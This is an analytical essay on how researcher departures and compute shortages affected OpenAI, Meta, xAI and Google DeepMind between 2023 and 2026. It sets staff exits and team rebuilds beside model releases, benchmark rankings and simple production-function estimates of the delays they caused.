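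The episode shows how much bargaining power a lab's staff have when they act together. If they had left, the board would have kept the company's contracts and models, but almost nobody who could improve the models. Their threat to move to Microsoft was credible largely because Microsoft had the data centres. They would have had much less power if their only alternative had been a start-up without chips.

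The events of November 2023 are weak evidence on whether people or compute matter more at the margin. In the Cobb–Douglas function, output falls to zero if either input does, whatever the weights. Microsoft could have done comparable damage by cutting off OpenAI's compute. Ordinary departures remove only a few per cent of the staff, and nobody tested the effect of a loss that small in November 2023.

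The letter also doesn't show how many people would have moved. Signing carried little risk for an employee once most colleagues had signed. Staff also had money at stake, since OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and a collapse would have made those shares nearly worthless. Some signatories may have cared more about saving the company than about working for Altman.

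Release dates are only weak evidence of delay. OpenAI had promised to open a store for customised versions of ChatGPT in November 2023 but opened it in January 2024. It showed its video generator, Sora, in February and released its next major model, GPT-4o, in May. OpenAI had not announced a date for GPT-4o, so outsiders can't tell whether the crisis delayed it by a few weeks.

The crisis did its lasting damage to relations among the company's leaders. Brockman blames it on interpersonal tensions that managers had not dealt with, and sees no direct link to the success of ChatGPT. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* traces both this crisis and the founding of Anthropic to disagreements over safety, including how quickly to release frontier models. These accounts are compatible, and neither suggests that a shortage of chips drove people out. Sutskever, who had sided with the board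 before signing the letter, left six months later.

### The exits of 2024

The table sets the best-known exits of 2024 beside OpenAI's main model releases.

| Month | Who left | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| May | Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist; Jan Leike, co-head of long-term safety research | GPT-4o |
| August | John Schulman, co-founder; Peter Deng, head of consumer products | |
| September | Mira Murati, chief technology officer; Bob McGrew, chief research officer; Barret Zoph, head of post-training | o1-preview |
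| October | Miles Brundage, adviser on readiness for advanced AI | |
| December | Alec Radford, researcher on the early GPT models | o1 |

Hetzner (2024) reported in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* that Leike resigned within hours of Sutskever. Fortune (2024) noted that only three of OpenAI's 11 founders remained after the August exits, and that one of them, Brockman, was on sabbatical. Brundage left as OpenAI disbanded the team he had advised. His exit was part of what The Obsolete Newsletter described as a wider loss of safety-minded staff.

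On 12 September 2024, less than two weeks before Murati, McGrew and Zoph announced their exits, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. A reasoning model is trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in a long series of written steps before it answers. Most of the work on o1-preview came before OpenAI's leaders left, and Pachocki dates the first convincing results to the middle of 2023, so the release isn't evidence that the company coped without them.

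The next model, o3, is a better test. It came out in April 2025, seven months after o1-preview, and was a large improvement. After leaving OpenAI, McGrew said in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the most interesting difference was o3's ability to use tools while reasoning, which the team had already wanted when it was training o1. The people who left therefore deserve some credit for the plan, but their former colleagues carried it out quickly.

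Sutskever's main contribution may have come earlier still. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, says in *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026) that some staff saw no reason to try something new while the existing methods worked. Chen credits Sutskever and Pachocki, among others, with the conviction to pursue reasoning anyway. If Sutskever had left in 2022, OpenAI might have started that work much later. By May 2024 OpenAI had already chosen to pursue reasoning, and Newsio (2024) reported that Pachocki, who had been there since 2017, would succeed Sutskever. How much a research leader's exit harms a lab thus depends a lot on its timing and on whether the successor believes in the same programme.

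### What went wrong with pre-training

After the exits, OpenAI had serious trouble with pre-training, but not with reasoning. In November 2025 Patel, Xie and Nishball wrote that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pre-training run for a new, widely deployed frontier model since GPT-4o. GPT-4o came out the day before Sutskever's departure, but that timing alone does not show that the departures caused the trouble.

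In the meantime, OpenAI had trained a bigger model, known internally as Orion, which it released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. GPT-4.5 was better than earlier models, but Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* finds that at launch it cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o for text sent to the model and ten times as much for text it produced. OpenAI stopped offering it to outside developers within months.

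Most of those who left had not been in charge of pre-training, which is evidence against blaming the departures. Zoph and Schulman had worked mainly on post-training, where OpenAI later did well, and Leike had worked on safety. McGrew and Sutskever oversaw research more broadly, so their exits could have hurt pre-training indirectly. Radford is the clearest case of a pre-training expert who left, but he did so in December 2024, after the first reports that Orion was disappointing.

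Other labs had similar problems without similar departures. The newsletter Understanding AI summarised reports from late 2024 that all three leading labs were disappointed by recent large training runs. According to those reports, a forthcoming version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of internal expectations, and Anthropic had postponed Claude 3.5 Opus. Anthropic was gaining people from OpenAI at the time, including Leike and Schulman. The Anthropic case is disputed, because Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling Laws* that Claude 3.5 Opus had finished training and performed well. Anthropic may therefore have withheld it for commercial reasons.

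Technical limits are a better explanation for 2024. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software and hardware set-up as GPT-4. Labs also lacked enough chips in one place for a much larger run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But a limit that affected every lab can't explain why OpenAI was still behind a year later. By then Google had released Gemini 3, and The Information attributed much of the model's strength to better pre-training, an area where OpenAI had "recently struggled".

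OpenAI had turned further towards reasoning than other labs had. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI CEO says merging LLM scaling and reasoning may bring* that Altman had begun calling pre-training the "old world". GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI prioritized post-training because extra compute brought a better return there.

Statements by OpenAI's leaders support this explanation but don't prove it. In *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*, an interview published on 1 December 2025, Chen said that he and Pachocki had spent half a year "building that muscle of pre-training" and assembling a strong team for it, which implies that OpenAI's pre-training had been weak. In a memo to staff in November, Altman accepted that ambitious bets might leave OpenAI "temporarily behind in the current regime". The Decoder, which reported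 the memo, also cited a person who said that a model in development, code-named Shallotpeat, was meant to fix bugs in pre-training. None of the three blamed departures, but leaders who want to keep their remaining staff and investors confident have little reason to say that those who left were hard to replace.

The shift to reasoning models probably explains most of OpenAI's weakness in 2025, and the technical problems behind GPT-4.5 made that shift more attractive. Limited compute also contributed to the shift. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, but heavy post-training of a model as large as GPT-4.5 would still have run into limits on time and experimental compute. With more chips, OpenAI could have given pre-training more attention.

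More chips would not have been enough, because people also had to find the bugs and focus on pre-training. Even a well-supplied lab can concentrate on only a limited number of things at once. Chen says that OpenAI's core research group had about 500 people working on roughly 300 projects, which he and Pachocki ranked every month or two to decide which got compute.

### How long the recovery took

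According to Chen, the repair work began around the middle of 2025, when Meta was also hiring OpenAI's researchers. He said that by the end of November OpenAI had internal models as good as Gemini 3. The position looked worse from outside the company. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman had warned staff to expect "rough vibes". Soon afterwards, he declared a "code red" and moved people and compute from other projects to ChatGPT.

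OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. According to Fortune (2025), an executive told reporters that the company's "code red" emergency had helped, but that it had been building the model "for many months". *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* noted that OpenAI said the improvements included pre-training. The code red had been in effect for only days before the release, so most of the improvement must have come from earlier work.

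OpenAI recovered more clearly with GPT-5.5, code-named Spud. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* reported that in the spring of 2026 Altman told employees that Spud's pre-training was complete, and that OpenAI decided to close the Sora app to free compute for Spud and other priorities. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reported the launch on 23 April. Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the model "a new class of intelligence", but the pre-training loss figures that Pachocki published are better evidence of recovery. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that the loss in those figures has fallen much faster since early 2026. Pachocki also writes that improved pre-training has made OpenAI's models much smarter even when they don't reason in words. Later that year OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, its first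 run of that size.

OpenAI therefore overcame the problem between December 2025 and April 2026, 19 to 23 months after GPT-4o. During that time, o1 and o3 kept it at or near the frontier. Once its leaders made pre-training a priority again, OpenAI took about six months to produce GPT-5.2 and another four or five to produce GPT-5.5. If the 2024 departures had destroyed knowledge that only a few people had, the recovery would probably have taken longer or depended on rehiring those people.

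### What the leavers built

By November 2025, Patel, Xie and Nishball considered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 the two best models in the world. Axios reported that Anthropic expected its annualized revenue to reach $9 billion by the end of that year. The departures of 2020 did little harm to OpenAI over the next two years, but they created a competitor that passed it in the fifth year.

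The effect on the frontier is harder to judge. Gemini 3 came out six days before Claude Opus 4.5, so the best model available that month would have been about as good without Anthropic, leaving aside what rivals learned from Anthropic and how hard they worked to keep up with it. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and Brockman has since conceded there is "some truth" in the complaint that OpenAI was late to agents. Without Anthropic, useful agents might have arrived later at every company.

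Anthropic probably also increased the amount of compute devoted to frontier models. It trained Claude on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, some of which those companies would otherwise have used for other work. OpenAI may even have benefited. Patel, Xie and Nishball estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips without using any TPUs, because Nvidia had to offer better terms once its largest customers had a serious alternative. Anthropic's huge orders helped make TPUs that alternative, as did Google's own success with them.

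The researchers who left in 2024 have contributed less to frontier AI. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised more than $1 billion but had released no model by the end of 2025. Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab, and William Fedus, another former OpenAI researcher, leads Periodic Labs, which applies AI to science. Axios points out that training one frontier-sized model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so even a famous founder with $1 billion can afford few failed experiments.

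Even so, the loss to the frontier was probably small. If the start-ups took a tenth of OpenAI's effective research labour out of frontier work, OpenAI's research output would fall by about 3%, assuming a weight of 0.7 on compute and an elasticity of 1. A lab that triples its compute every year would lose about as much output if its chips arrived 15 days late. Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic, where they could continue frontier work, although Schulman later moved to Thinking Machines Lab. Reasoning, OpenAI's most valuable idea at the time, spread to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic within months, by McGrew's account. The exits of 2024 may have slowed the frontier slightly, but the founding of Anthropic probably sped it up by more.

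## Meta and xAI, two labs with ample compute that rebuilt their teams

OpenAI was often short of chips while it was losing people, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two shortages. Meta and xAI had more chips than most labs, and both rebuilt their research teams in 2025 and 2026. If researchers and compute are complements, losing people should slow labs like these the most, because people are their scarcer input.

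The CES function gives a rough estimate of how much more output a lab with ample compute loses when researchers leave. At a typical lab, with a weight of 0.7 on compute, a 1% loss of research labour lowers research output by about 0.3%. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 0.5, the same loss lowers output by about 0.46% at a lab with twice as much compute per researcher, and by about 0.63% at a lab with four times as much. If the elasticity is 1, the drop is about 0.3% however much compute the lab has.

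### How Meta lost the Llama team

Meta published its first Llama model in February 2023, in a paper with 14 authors. The Decoder's *Meta reportedly shifting resources from AI research to generative AI for products* cites an early Wall Street Journal count, in which six of the 14 had left or said they would. Eight of OPT's 19 authors, who had worked on an earlier Meta language model, had also left. By May 2025, only Hugo Touvron, Xavier Martinet and Faisal Azhar of the Llama authors remained at Meta, according to Business Insider.

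Several of the researchers who left Meta joined Mistral, a Paris start-up co-founded by former Meta researchers. TechRepublic's *Will Meta's Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?* reports that others joined Anthropic, Cohere and Thinking Machines Lab. All of these companies except Anthropic had far fewer chips than Meta. This scattering probably set frontier AI back more than if the whole team had moved to OpenAI.

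A shortage of compute may have contributed to the exits, even at a company as rich as Meta. Maginative's *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention* describes unrest at FAIR, Meta's long-standing research lab, as researchers competed for limited computing resources and the company turned towards products. A lab with many chips can still leave some researchers short of compute, because managers decide which teams get the chips.

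Llama 4 came out in April 2025 to a lukewarm reception, and Meta delayed its largest version, Behemoth, which had performance problems, according to *Meta Loses Majority of Llama AI Creators Amid Talent Exodus, Model Delays*. The early departures of Llama's creators didn't stop Meta from releasing Llama 3.1 in July 2024, which came close to the best closed models of the time, so losing them may not explain Llama 4's problems.

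The exits also look too small to explain the failure. Suppose the 11 leavers accounted for a quarter of Meta's effective research labour, they all left as soon as the first paper came out, and Meta never replaced them. With a weight of 0.7 on compute and an elasticity of 1, research output would fall by 8%. Over the 26 months between the first Llama and Llama 4, that would add up to a delay of about two months. With an elasticity of 0.5 and twice the usual compute per researcher, the delay would be three and a half months. These assumptions favour the view that the exits mattered, except that they ignore bad decisions by whoever took over, and a research leader who backs the wrong design can waste far more than one person's work.

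Meta first reorganised its existing staff, splitting its AI organisation into a products team and a unit called AGI Foundations, which would develop Llama, according to an internal memo from its chief product officer, Chris Cox. McKay's *Meta Splits AI Division to Speed Up Product Rollouts Amid Talent Exodus* reported no job cuts. Within months, Meta had decided that the reorganisation wasn't enough.

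### From a new team to a competitive model

In the summer of 2025 Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, and recruited researchers from rivals with record pay offers. *Muse Wonder*, which Meta published on 12 October 2026, says the company began "a ground-up overhaul" of its AI work 14 months earlier, in about August 2025. Meta rebuilt its software as well as its team.

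The new organisation released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, eight months after the overhaul began. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* calls it a first step in scaling. Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* reports major gains in coding and tool use. On 2 September, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 on the Artificial Analysis index, placing third behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) notes that this version was available only to Meta's partners, in a limited preview.

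Meta therefore took about 13 months to produce a competitive model. OpenAI took about ten months to go from starting its pre-training repairs to GPT-5.5, but it already had some of the best reasoning models and didn't replace most of its team.

How competitive Meta has become depends on the test. In October it launched Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full, which scored 56 on a revised version of the index, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Chen, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, 2026). Two weeks later Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index again. On that version, Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50. *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives Muse Wonder's score as 44, 14 points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

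Most of the new index consists of tests with private questions or answers, which labs can't easily train for. Meta's earlier scores may therefore have overstated its models' abilities. But Artificial Analysis also added new coding and science tasks, and Muse Wonder Full still came first on one of the nine tests. The change of index alone isn't enough to tell whether Meta had tuned its models too closely to the old tests or its models were weaker at the new tasks.

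Meta also published a comparison of Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full on two sets of tasks, one that post-training had targeted and one that it hadn't. When the two models scored equally on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full scored higher on the others. Meta attributes this to larger and stronger base models (models before post-training), and it trained the Muse Wonder series at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data centre. If Meta is right, extra compute produced broader ability than more post-training of the smaller model would have. But Meta chose the tasks, and better data may also have made the new base models stronger.

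Meta had plenty of chips when it trained Llama 4, so chips alone clearly weren't enough. Between Llama 4 and Muse Spark 1.3, the company changed its researchers, research leaders and software, and these changes must account for much of its recovery.

However, the new staff would probably have taken much longer without Meta's chips. Some came from start-ups that had well-known researchers but far less compute. Albergotti reported that Andrew Tulloch came from Thinking Machines Lab, and Axios reported that Meta hired the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence. At Meta they had enough compute to release four versions of Muse Spark in five months and train a larger series soon afterwards.

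Meta's recovery also continued while some of its new hires were leaving. Axios reported that several of Meta's prized recruits had left by July 2026, some of them for OpenAI. These exits may have done little damage because the recruits had had little time to build team-specific capital, though any harm could still show up in later models.

### xAI loses all its co-founders

Elon Musk launched xAI in March 2023 with 11 co-founders, several from Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. By 28 March 2026, all 11 had left, according to The Next Web (2026).

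| When they left | Co-founders |
|---|---|
| Before 2026 | Kyle Kosic, Christian Szegedy, Igor Babuschkin |
| January to mid-March 2026 | Greg Yang, Tony Wu, Jimmy Ba, Toby Pohlen, Guodong Zhang, Zihang Dai |
| Late March 2026 | Manuel Kroiss, Ross Nordeen |

xAI's founders left for different reasons. SentiSense's *All 11 xAI Founders Left, Elon Musk Rebuilds After Leadership Exodus* reports that Babuschkin started a venture capital firm, Yang had health problems and Kosic returned to OpenAI. Ba resigned within a day of Wu, who had led the reasoning team, reportedly amid tension over demands for better models. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought xAI on 2 February, about a week before Ba and Wu left, so the change of ownership may also have contributed.

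Musk reorganised the company twice in about a month. On 11 February he told staff that xAI would have four main areas: the Grok chatbot, coding, video, and a project called Macrohard, a software company run by AI agents (Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026)). On 12 March, the day Zhang announced his exit, Musk wrote that xAI was "not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations (Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026)). The company was also cutting staff, and Musk had announced such a rebuilding at least once before, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again*.

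Musk was planning for even more compute at the same time. He said the purpose of SpaceX's purchase was to build data centres in orbit (Fortune, 2026). But he also admitted that Grok trailed its rivals at coding, and said xAI would catch up by the middle of 2026. To help, he hired two senior executives, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, from the coding start-up Cursor (The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"*).

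### Grok's rank and xAI's chips

xAI has had a large supply of chips for most of its short life. In 2024 it opened Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 100,000 Nvidia chips, and it later expanded the site and added a second one, Colossus 2. Grok's rank didn't rise steadily with them. Grok 4 briefly led the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025, but by early 2026 Grok had fallen well behind.

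xAI recovered quickly after the rebuilding began. On the index as it stood in August 2026, Grok 4.3 scored 38, Grok 4.5 scored 56 and Grok 4.6 scored 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August, exactly five months after Musk's announcement. Its score matched that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and was two points below that of Claude Opus 5. On long office tasks, it needed about half as many steps as Claude Opus 5, but its work was not as good.

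Grok 4.5 accounted for 18 of the 23 points gained since Grok 4.3. It was the first model that xAI trained with Cursor, according to Moon's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). Grok 4.6 added the other five points in just over a month. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) attributes the model's stronger foundation to a longer supplemental training run, better data on engineering and technical subjects, a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters) and a better training recipe. The team also used Grok 4.5 to rewrite the worked examples for post-training. The longer run needed more chips, but most of the other improvements depended on people deciding what to change.

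New staff and Cursor's help therefore probably did more for this recovery than new chips did. The comparison is uncertain because xAI's chip supply was growing too, and outsiders don't know how much compute went into each model. Cursor may have supplied data as well as expertise, and a lab could in principle buy data without hiring anyone.

SpaceX's deal to rent chips to Anthropic is better evidence that a shortage of chips wasn't the main thing holding Grok back. SpaceX can end the deal at short notice, so it could take the chips back if it thought they would do much more for Grok than the rent was worth. SpaceX may want the income, and some of the capacity may suit running models better than training them. Still, a lab whose research badly needed chips would be unlikely to rent so many to a competitor with better models.

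The deal also limits how much xAI's troubles slow frontier AI. Like researchers, chips can move from a lab that can't use them well to one that can, and Anthropic's models were ahead of Grok throughout this period.

xAI's return to the frontier didn't last long. It released Grok 4.7 on 21 September (Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). Musk had said a week earlier that the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 5.0 rather than 5.1, and still needed work on handling images and other media, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). Claude Opus 5 had been on the index since at least 12 August, so by Musk's own comparison Grok was at least 40 days behind Anthropic. No Grok model was among the top six when Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October.

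On 10 November Musk said that xAI's next model, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and predicted that Grok 5 could overtake Opus 5.5 within months (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026)). Grok 4.8, which has 2.5 trillion parameters, was also late. In mid-September Musk had said it would finish training that week, according to 凤凰网. He may have meant only pre-training, but eight weeks later the model was still in reinforcement learning.

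Musk blamed the delay partly on a rewrite of xAI's software. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026), the company replaced two widely used tools, JAX and SGLang, with its own C and C++ systems for reinforcement learning and for running models. It also extensively revised its data. More chips wouldn't have made the rewrite much faster. Engineers often want to replace code written by people who have left, so the departures may have contributed to the decision, but Musk didn't give that as a reason.

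His forecast for Grok 5 isn't absurd. In March he promised to close the gap in coding by the middle of the year, and he was only a few weeks late on at least one test of software tasks, Terminal-Bench, where Grok 4.6 was level with the leaders in August. But Anthropic keeps improving its models, so Grok 5 could pass Claude Opus 5.5 and still not be the best model available.

### Were both labs already behind?

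One objection is that Meta and xAI were behind before their people left, so poor results caused the exits rather than the other way around. This is largely right for xAI. Only three of its 11 co-founders left before 2026, and Grok lost its lead while most of the others were still there. The coding weakness Musk admitted in March must have come mainly from work done in 2025. If the reports of tension over performance are accurate, poor results also drove Ba out.

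The reply is weaker for Meta. OpenAI released GPT-4 a month after the first Llama, so Meta was behind the frontier when the Llama authors began to leave. But its position improved with Llama 3.1, and most of the authors had left before Llama 4 disappointed. The departures came early enough to have done some harm, though any delay was probably only a few months.

xAI's losses may have cost it even less time. Suppose the co-founders who left in early 2026 accounted for a third of its effective research labour, and the lab had twice the usual compute per researcher. With an elasticity of 0.5, research output would fall by 19% until xAI replaced them. Over the five months before Grok 4.6, this would mean a delay of about a month. If they had stayed, Grok 4.6 might have come out in July instead of August, provided they would have made the same changes. Musk evidently doubted that, since he blamed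 the way the company had been built. Newcomers may have found it easier to drop methods that the founders had chosen, much as outsiders moved into some scientists' fields after their deaths.

The rebuilding periods, five months at xAI and 13 at Meta, are probably close to the shortest a lab could manage. xAI had led the index less than a year earlier and could draw on Cursor, while Meta started again with new software and new leaders. Both belonged to companies that could pay for a second team without giving up their chips. A start-up that lost its founding researchers would have to persuade investors to fund replacements, and might run out of money before it had a model to show them.

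## Google DeepMind's departures and recovery in 2026

Meta and xAI both changed their teams before their models recovered, whereas Google DeepMind kept most of its staff in 2026. It did lose several leaders, including three of the four people who had jointly led Gemini, its family of frontier models. Gemini had already fallen well behind by then, but less than three months after the last of these leaders left, a Gemini model had the highest score on the Artificial Analysis index.

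### From first place to a model that never came out

Gemini 3 Pro was one of the two best models in the world when it came out in November 2025. It scored 56% on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, more than ten points above the previous best (Artificial Analysis, 2025). It soon lost its lead, and *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives the scores on a new version of the index as 51 for GPT-5.2, 49 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 48 for Gemini 3 Pro.

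Google was back in first place by 19 February 2026, when Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) put Google's new model four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. Later accounts tend to date Google's decline from Gemini 3, which is about three months too early. But the February model was already weak in an area that would soon matter a great deal, since four other models beat it on GDPval-AA, which tests agents on realistic office tasks.

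By April Google was behind. That month, as Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, co-founder Sergey Brin addressed hundreds of Google employees at a town hall and urged DeepMind to move faster, Cai reported for Reuters in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*. On 10 June Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out almost five points ahead of any other lab's best model.

Gemini fell in the rankings partly because the tests changed. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave half of the weight in its index to three agentic tests, covering office work, computer tasks and customer service at a bank. This hurt Gemini more than most models, though agents were also the products rivals were selling most successfully.

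Google calls its flagship models Pro and its smaller, cheaper ones Flash. At the company's developer conference in May, chief executive Sundar Pichai promised the next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June. Nolan counts three release dates that the model missed. In late June Google changed the training data to improve the model's coding, but the results were disappointing, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance* (2026).

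On 7 August, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, wrote in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* that Google had silently cancelled the model. Three days later, Nolan quoted a Google spokesperson as saying that it was still in testing, but Google never released it.

### The exits of June and August

Noam Shazeer and John Jumper left in June, when Gemini 3.5 Pro should have come out. Shazeer co-led Gemini. Jumper was best known for his work on proteins rather than language models, so his departure probably had less direct effect on Gemini.

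The larger upheaval came on 5 August, when Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years to found a start-up called Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. Dean and Vinyals were Gemini's technical co-leads. On the same day Demis Hassabis, who had co-founded DeepMind, gave up daily control of the lab to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer and Gemini's remaining co-lead, took over. Alphabet's shares fell 4–5%.

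The founders of Discovery Loop left on good terms. The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* reports that Alphabet invested in the company and that Google will supply its compute for the first year. The founders had come up with the idea only weeks earlier. They want AI to propose experiments, run them and learn from the results, starting with research on machine learning.

The leadership change was smaller than it looked. Five people told Cai that Kavukcuoglu had been overseeing Gemini's development for more than a year, and two said that Hassabis had handed over most of that work soon after the project began in 2023. Kavukcuoglu was therefore in charge of Gemini during both the slump and the recovery, although the new job added the final say on DeepMind's major decisions.

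### Arrivals and departures

In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) published a wider count of DeepMind's staff by the British data company Zeki Data. Zeki used public information, compiled in August 2026, on 20,900 people at ten companies. It counted research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers and people in similar roles, and excluded managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff.

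| Lab | People who joined for each one who left | Average annual growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About 12 in the second quarter of 2023, about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 27% |
| Meta | 3 in 2025 | Not published |
| OpenAI | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% |
| Anthropic | 22 in 2025 | 152% |

DeepMind's ratio of joiners to leavers fell a long way, but the ratio doesn't show how many people left. When two people join for each one who leaves, a lab grows by the same number of people as it loses. At that ratio, DeepMind would be losing 27% of its research staff a year if it was still growing by 27%, but only 5% if its growth had slowed to 5%.

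Google told Axios in July that a smaller share of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job had accepted (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*). Both statements could be true even while Zeki's ratio was falling, because hiring fewer people lowers the ratio even if no more people leave.

The latest ratio is also the least reliable, because Zeki compiled its data before the third quarter ended and people don't always update their public profiles promptly. Zeki also excludes managers and executives, so its data may omit some of the leaders whose exits drew the most attention.

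Other figures in the same data are easier to interpret. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the hires for such roles in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Its share fell to 18.6% by 2025–26, and Zeki found no steeper regional fall at any major AI lab. The AlphaFold2 paper, published in 2021, had 29 authors, and 13 have since left DeepMind. They left gradually, at about 11% a year.

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, pointed out that DeepMind's position worsened as it tightened its rules on publishing research. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind was holding back some sensitive papers on generative AI for six months so that competitors couldn't use them. These rules may drive away some of the researchers whose methods they protect. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, but "suddenly they were asked to build products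 for Google".

### Gemini 4

Google kept releasing smaller models during the slump. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, counted Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in early September, as the fourth Flash model since May. Google had still not released a flagship model.

On 30 September, eight weeks after the reorganisation, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave it 53 points, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.8 Flash had already made up 11 of those 23 points. Google had therefore kept improving its models all summer but lacked a large model good enough to release.

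At first only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use Argon. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some Google employees had found Argon lacking in internal tests, a claim Google denied. The general release came on 13 October.

Gemini 4 Carbon followed on 28 October. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave it 59 points on the newly revised index, one more than Claude Opus 5.5. Carbon came first in four of the nine tests, but not in coding or office work. The public could not use it until 10 November.

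Google's lead lasted less than three weeks. Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 on 18 November and ranked third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Argon had scored 50 on the same version of the index, so Google gained about 11 points in seven weeks.

Google hasn't published sales figures, which would be a useful check on these scores. Kavukcuoglu said that Neon had set records for daily use in Google's coding product and in the Gemini app but declined to give numbers, according to 财联社's *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026).

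Google's troubles had little effect on the frontier, because Anthropic and OpenAI kept advancing. Even at the high point of Google's recovery, the best score on the index was 59, and it would have been 58 without Google.

### Did departures cause the slump?

The June exits came too late to have caused the slump, since Google was already behind by April. Even after June, the famous exits should have delayed Google only slightly. Suppose the June and August departures each removed a tenth of DeepMind's effective research labour, and Google replaced no one. With a weight of 0.7 on compute and an elasticity of 1, these losses would have delayed Google by about five days by the time it announced Argon. If people and compute are complements, the delay would have been even shorter, because Google was short of chips. This calculation ignores any harm from losing the people who set Gemini's direction,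 but that harm would take longer to appear.

Earlier, less famous departures more plausibly explain why DeepMind fell behind. Kan and colleagues say they had told clients months before August that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab, partly because so many people had left its reinforcement learning teams. Labs use reinforcement learning to train models for long coding tasks, where Gemini was weakest. One engineer who left Google for OpenAI in July 2024, after nine years, co-led OpenAI's first coding-agent team and now runs its coding product, Codex. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's best-known work on reinforcement learning, also left to found a start-up.

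However, Kan and colleagues don't say how many people left those teams or when. The people who stayed, along with any new hires, produced Argon within months.

### Coding and morale

Google's neglect of coding explains more of the slump. DeepMind engineers told both Nolan and Axios that Google had been busy defending its search business against ChatGPT while rivals worked on coding agents. Three of the engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed this for the delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro, and Google's spokesperson accepted that the company needed to improve in coding and agentic work.

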